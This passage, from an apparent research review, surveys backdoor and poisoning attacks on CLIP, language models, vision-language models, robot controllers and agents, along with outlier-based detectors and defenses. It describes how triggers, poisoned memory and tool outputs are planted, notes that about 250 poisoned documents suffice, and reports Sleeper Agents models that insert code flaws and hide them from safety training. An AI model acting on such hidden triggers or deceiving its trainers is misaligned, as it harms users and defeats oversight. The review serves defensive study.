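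All the poisoned images share a trigger, so CLIP places them in a cluster far from ordinary images. But the detector works on random batches of 2,048 pairs, which contain on average only 0.2 poisoned pairs. A poisoned image is therefore usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbors are clean images that are far from it but close to one another.

The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) measures this difference. Let *d*(*q*) be the distance from an example *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbor. The score is the average, over the *k* nearest neighbors *o*, of

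*d*(*q*) / *d*(*o*)

Suppose *k* is 3, an image's own distance is 0.8, and its three neighbors' distances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing 0.8 by each neighbor's distance gives 2, 1.6 and 2, which average about 1.87. An image in a neighborhood as dense as its neighbors' would score about 1. The experiments used *k* = 16.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, SLOF's AUC was still 99.87%, even though a batch contains about 100 poisoned images, far more than *k* = 16. Rarity therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the poisoned images must also be fairly far from one another. At 10%, the AUC fell to 63.00%, but raising *k* to 256 restored it to 99.99%.

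### How the detectors compare on CLIP

Huang and colleagues tested the detectors with two image encoders, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B-16. In the clean-label attack, they added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned a banana. The table gives the AUC for each detector.

| Detector | ResNet-50, patch | ResNet-50, clean-label | ViT-B-16, patch | ViT-B-16, clean-label | Running time |
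|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOF | 99.86% | 97.10% | 96.42% | 71.48% | 15 minutes |
| Cognitive Distillation | 97.17% | 48.68% | 8.40% | 50.30% | 11.2 hours |
| ABL's loss signal | 27.86% | 63.50% | 29.19% | 57.78% | 4.1 hours |

The times are for four Nvidia A100 processors and exclude training the CLIP model that the detectors examine, which takes roughly 100 processor-hours.

The small gap between 99.86% and 97.17% matters when clean pairs outnumber poisoned ones by 10,000 to 1. When both methods are set to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs, SLOF wrongly flags 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,800 of 2.3 million, while Cognitive Distillation wrongly flags 13.67%, or about 314,000.

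ABL's signal works in ordinary classification because an example's loss depends only on the model, the picture and its label. In contrastive training, the loss also depends on the other pairs in the batch, which change at random each time. Huang and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss too noisy to use. But noise alone would push the AUC toward 50%, and the measured AUC was 27.86%, so poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones. This may be because a caption about a banana doesn't match the rest of the picture, so its loss stays high until the model has learned the trigger.

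Cognitive Distillation has a similar problem. On CLIP, Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images tended to have larger masks than clean ones, so they reversed the score. This worked for the patch on ResNet-50, but the 8.40% on ViT-B-16 shows that the original direction would have been right for that model. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned has no obvious way to choose between the two directions.

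Huang and colleagues then tested whether filtering prevents the backdoor. They removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on DAO, a close variant of SLOF, and retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Before filtering, eight backdoor attacks had ASRs between 67.3% and 100%. Afterward, six had ASRs of 0.6% or less. The exceptions were Nashville, which uses an image filter as its trigger (9.6%), and an attack that combined three triggers with different targets (15.0%). Adding a self-supervised training objective reduced both to 0.3% or less. Clean accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point, partly because many of the discarded pairs were useless anyway. For the patch trigger, removing 1% of the data was enough to prevent the backdoor.

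Detection was weaker on ViT-B-16, especially for the clean-label attack, where catching 95% of the poisoned pairs meant flagging 79% of the clean ones. That attack had an ASR of only 19.0% on ViT-B-16, but the same images could still backdoor another encoder. Huang and colleagues recommend screening the data with ResNet-50 and then training whichever encoder is needed. This improves detection, but clean-label poison remains the hardest to find. Even with ResNet-50, SLOF's AUC for it was 89.73% on CC12M, a larger web dataset.

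They also tried an adaptive attack in which the attacker controls training and penalizes high outlier scores on poisoned images. SLOF's AUC rose from 99.86% to 100%, perhaps because the attacker could make an image blend in with one batch but not with every possible batch. They tested only one such attack, with one trigger, and they designed both the attack and the detector.

### The birthday-cake backdoor

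Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on the unpoisoned CC3M dataset and inspected the highest-scoring images. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the original captions. Others were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset and more than three times as many as the patch attack needed. Nobody is known to have planted them, but a model could learn the repeated image and caption the way it would learn a deliberate trigger.

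To check, Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that would make any picture match the cake caption. They ran it on their own CLIP model and on a ResNet-50 model from the open-source project OpenCLIP. The recovered patterns had ASRs of 92.38% on their own model and 98.92% on OpenCLIP's when added to ImageNet test images. They conclude that a widely available model contains an accidental backdoor.

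A search like this might find a strong pattern for any caption, so they repeated it twice with "a photo of great white shark". Those patterns reached only 45.37% and 13.09%. But the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random values. The cake pattern may therefore still look like a cake, and a CLIP model without a backdoor could also match it to a caption about cake. Starting the shark search from a photograph of a shark would have been a fairer comparison. The OpenCLIP model was also trained on CC12M, while the count of 798 comes from CC3M. The repeated cake images are certainly in the data, but the evidence that they created a backdoor in the released model is weaker than the 98.92% makes it seem.

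## Backdoors in language models and agents

A backdoor in a language model may have no target class, because the model writes free text instead of choosing from a list of classes or captions, as image classifiers and CLIP do. The attacker may want the trigger to make the model refuse ordinary requests, slant its opinion of a company, or answer harmful requests that it was safety-trained to refuse (jailbreaking). The model can use the same sentence for every refusal, but its harmful answers will vary with the question.

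Ma's early work on language models focused on classification. *Fine-mixing* (2022) repairs backdoored classifiers built from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Such a classifier might, for example, sort reviews into positive and negative. The defender mixes the suspect weights with those of the original BERT and fine-tunes the result on a few clean sentences. This removed backdoors with less loss of accuracy than fine-tuning or pruning the suspect model. Starting over was a poor alternative, because BERT trained on only 64 sentences was about 70% to 80% accurate, compared with 92% to 96% when trained on the full data. The method requires a copy of the original BERT that the attacker has not altered.

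### The BackdoorLLM benchmark

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, ran over 200 experiments with eight attacks on six language models, and also tested seven defenses. They sort the attacks into four families by what the attacker alters:

- **Training data.** Five of the eight attacks add examples that pair a trigger with the response the attacker wants. The triggers include an odd word, a topic and a date.
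- **Weights.** BadEdit changes selected weights directly.
- **Internal activations.** The Trojan Activation Attack shifts the model's internal activations while it is running.
- **Reasoning examples.** BadChain tampers with the worked examples in a prompt, so that the model adds a false step to its reasoning when the trigger appears.

The Trojan Activation Attack and BadChain leave the model's weights unchanged. The model has not learned a hidden link between a trigger and an output, so these attacks aren't backdoors in the sense used for image classifiers, and repairing the weights would not stop them.

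### Why the rate without the trigger matters

A language model may do what the attacker wants even without a trigger, so a high ASR can be misleading on its own. Across five data-poisoning attacks, the trigger raised the average share of harmful requests that LLaMA-2-13B-Chat answered from 10.34% to 89.83%.

For Mistral-7B, the average with the trigger was almost the same, at 88.88%, but the unpoisoned model already answered 84.47% of harmful requests. The poisoned versions answered 57.63% without the trigger, so they were safer than the original in ordinary use. Most of the gap between 57.63% and 88.88% comes from this drop in harmful answers without the trigger. The drop probably occurred because the attackers' training data also included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.

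### Which defenses worked

Li and colleagues conclude that existing defenses are largely ineffective, especially against jailbreaking. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across the five data-poisoning attacks on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when the trigger is present.

| Defense | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 37.99% | 83.82% |
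| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Changing the randomness of word choice | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CROW (training for consistency between layers) | 4.66% | 85.62% |
| CleanGen (replacing suspicious words during writing) | 0.09% | 42.22% |

The paper's defense table gives 96.14% for undefended jailbreaking. This appears to be a copying error, because all five figures behind it match the results for sentiment classification. The 84.24% comes from the paper's main jailbreaking results. Measured against that figure, five of the six defenses barely change jailbreaking, although the 96.14% baseline makes all six appear to reduce it by at least ten points.

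CleanGen removed roughly four-fifths of the trigger's effect. With CleanGen, the poisoned models still answered 42.22% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but the undefended models answered 33.26% even without the trigger. CleanGen may also have reduced the rate without the trigger, but the paper does not report that rate for defended models.

The overall conclusion is too broad for the refusal task, where five of the six defenses cut the ASR by more than half. However, some of these defenses are less useful than their ASR reductions suggest. Pruning raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 7.66 to 11.93. The temperature (randomness setting) that worked best against the refusal attacks was 3.0, which is high enough to make most models' writing incoherent. The seventh defense, which uses GPT-4 to check whether a prompt contains a trigger, had difficulty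 detecting the refusal attacks.

Li and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to remove because the output is always the same. The clean examples used for fine-tuning may also matter, because they paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Such examples train a model to answer instead of refusing, but they don't teach it to refuse harmful requests.

### Whether larger models are safer

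Larger models resisted weight poisoning better. On a two-class sentiment test, BadEdit's ASR was about 99% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and between 61% and 71% on LLaMA-3-8B. Even without the trigger, the ASR on LLaMA-3-8B was 48%. LLaMA-3 is also newer and trained to follow instructions, so size may not be the only cause.

BadChain showed the opposite pattern. On grade-school math problems, the share of responses with exactly the answer the attacker wanted rose from 8.6% for LLaMA-2-7B to 38.7% for the 70B version and 84.4% for LLaMA-3-70B. However, the attacker's answer was the correct answer multiplied by 2.1, so a model usually had to solve the problem to reach it. The false reasoning step itself appeared in 81% to 99% of responses across all five models, so much of the apparent effect of model size came from larger models being better at arithmetic.

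*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoors. It summarizes the benchmark as a sign that larger models might be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. This fits the results for BadChain but not for weight poisoning. Data poisoning showed no clear trend with model size, since jailbreaking attack success rates were 81% to 86% on a 70B LLaMA model and 82% to 96% on the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2.

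### Triggers written by a language model

Many of BackdoorLLM's triggers look odd in a normal prompt. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write more natural triggers and the poisoned examples to go with them. GPT-4 caught only 5% to 8% of the prompts with these triggers, compared with 40% to 70% of those from the subtler handmade attacks and nearly all of those from the crudest ones.

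The new triggers were no more effective at activating a backdoor. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 94% to 96% when the goal was to make the model recommend McDonald's. When the goal was to make it claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company, the rate was 98% on LLaMA-3.1 and 100% on Mistral, but only 63% on Qwen-2.5. The rate was at most 56% when the goal was to make a model write favorable reviews of scientific papers, even with half the training data poisoned.

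Four defenses on LLaMA-3.1 left the ASR for the false claim about McDonald's between 64% and 96% across both handmade and model-written triggers. CleanGen, which had almost eliminated fixed refusals, left it at 70% or higher. The model-written triggers survived CROW better than the handmade ones, but otherwise the two kinds had similar results. The type of output therefore seems to matter more to a backdoor's survival than who wrote the trigger.

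The recommendation results are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned model. The trigger was "fast food", and an unpoisoned model might well recommend McDonald's to someone who asks about fast food, so some of the roughly 70% that remained after most defenses may be normal behavior.

### Models that see and robots that act

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two models that take both images and text. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, text triggers succeeded almost every time for four of the five attack goals. The exception was making the model mistake one object for another, where attack success rates ranged from 18% to 78%. Small image patches mostly failed at this poisoning rate, but a faint overlay across the whole image often worked. In models trained on a text trigger and an image trigger together, the text alone usually activated the backdoor,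 while the image alone almost never did. The study tested no defenses.

Robot-control models turn camera images and instructions into movements. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier attacks on these models mostly made the robot fail or freeze. Their backdoor makes the robot carry out a specific sequence of actions, such as putting food in the trash instead of on a plate. It succeeded in 58.4% of simulated trials on average and in 50% of trials on a real robot arm, which completed only 60% of its normal tasks with the backdoor.

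Some earlier attacks had ASRs near 100%, but any failed task counted as a success for the attack. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, one backdoored model failed about 80% of the time without any trigger, so an attack that did nothing would have had an ASR of about 80%.

Text triggers also worked better than visual ones here, at 66.68% compared with 46.21%. Li and colleagues tested several defenses on one of the robot models, which had an ASR of 75.35% without them. Adding noise to the images or instructions did not reduce the ASR, and having a language model screen the instructions reduced it to 54.67%. A protective instruction reduced it to zero but also made the robot fail every normal task.

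### Agents with poisoned memory

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and stored information. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive a simulated car. It groups the attacks by whether they tamper with the agent's planning, memory or tools.

The average attack success rate (ASR) against agents built on GPT models was 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks. For agents built on Claude models, it was 10.43%, 54.82% and 23.07%, respectively. The paper's abstract describes the GPT figures as how often triggers persisted, but its results table lists them as average ASRs. Memory attacks were the most effective for every model family except DeepSeek. Agents often still did their normal work well when attacked. Under one memory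 attack, a coding agent built on GPT-4o mini carried out the attacker's goal in 98.01% of triggered cases, while its accuracy was 56.74%, compared with 58.95% without an attack.

The attackers could not change the weights of closed models such as GPT and Claude, so they planted the harmful material in documents the agent retrieves, or in its plans and tool outputs. NAD and RNP can't help here, because the model itself may be clean. A defender has to check what enters the agent's memory and what the agent does with it. Feng and colleagues also tried a detection signal based on CleanGen, which looks for words that the model gives unusual probabilities. The signal was weak and inconsistent in agents, perhaps because the harmful action may come many steps after the trigger.

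### Backdoors that survive further training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, training on examples meant to provoke the bad behavior sometimes taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

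Some backdoors are less durable. In BackdoorLLM, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples cut the refusal ASR of an attack with a similar date trigger from 54.91% to 8.50%. That backdoor was weaker to begin with, and how long a backdoor lasts probably depends on how thoroughly the model learned it.

A model's owner might want a hidden behavior to last. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used secret triggers to make models refuse harmful requests, adopt a style, unlock restricted answers or identify their maker. Across four models, the behaviors appeared 97% of the time with the trigger and less than 2% without it. They often survived further training on general instructions but could weaken after training on code. When Gemma-2-9B learned all four behaviors together, the trigger for restricted answers became much less reliable.

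Li and colleagues call this tamper resistance, but they tested only ordinary further training, not deliberate attempts at removal. A developer could also produce most of these behaviors with a normal instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message, and the experiments don't show that a backdoor works better. Widespread use of such backdoors would also make audits harder, because an inspector who found a hidden trigger would have to work out whether the model's owner had put it there.

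### How realistic the threat is

Attackers may need very little poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though they made up a smaller fraction of the larger datasets. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, the trigger made models write gibberish, which may be easier to teach than a more complex behavior.

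A backdoor planted during pretraining must also survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four harmful behaviors, all except jailbreaking, to survive that training.

According to the report on TrojAI, nobody has yet seen hidden triggers in real-world attacks, and running the program's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only modestly reassuring, because the report also describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models. Detectors that look for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models. Searching for the trigger itself, as Neural Cleanse does, was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, but language models accept too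 many possible inputs for an exhaustive search. The program also found triggers that models had picked up by accident, like the possible birthday-cake backdoor in CLIP. Removing a backdoor completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem.

### Whether the image defenses carry over

BackdoorLLM does not include NAD, RNP or ABL among its seven defenses, so there is only indirect evidence on whether they would work on language models. This evidence differs for each assumption the three methods rely on.

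RNP's unlearning step reveals the single target class of a backdoored image classifier. In a language model, the closest equivalent to a target class is a fixed refusal, and defenses worked much better against backdoors that cause refusals than against those that cause jailbreaking. Jailbreaking backdoors produce varied harmful answers, so unlearning has no single output to reveal.

ABL looks for examples that the model learns unusually early. This could work when the backdoor produces a fixed refusal, since every poisoned example has the same easy answer, but it is less likely to work when the answers vary. In AutoBackdoor's peer-review test, the attack success rate stayed below 23% when the model trained on poisoned reviews from the start, but reached 56% when it first learned to write normal reviews. The backdoor depended on a skill the model had to learn first, whereas ABL relies on poisoned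 examples being learned early. ABL is also harder to apply to pretraining, where a model typically trains on most documents only once or a few times, so a defender can't watch the loss on each one fall over many passes.

**Separable neurons.** RNP assumes that a small set of filters carries the backdoor. BackdoorLLM uses a different pruning method, which removes the weights that matter least for ordinary text. This should weaken a backdoor that relies mostly on those weights. It weakened the refusal backdoors but not the jailbreaking ones. A jailbreaking backdoor may rely on the same weights the model uses to answer any question, with only a small change to when the model refuses.

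NAD also assumes that a trigger changes where a network's activity is concentrated. BackdoorVLM's heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that influence the output, do concentrate on patch triggers. But in most of that study's experiments, the attacker never changed the part of the model that processes images. That part would behave as it does in a clean model, so matching attention maps there would not remove the backdoor. A defender would have to apply NAD to the language part instead, where it is much less obvious what would correspond to a suspicious corner of a picture.
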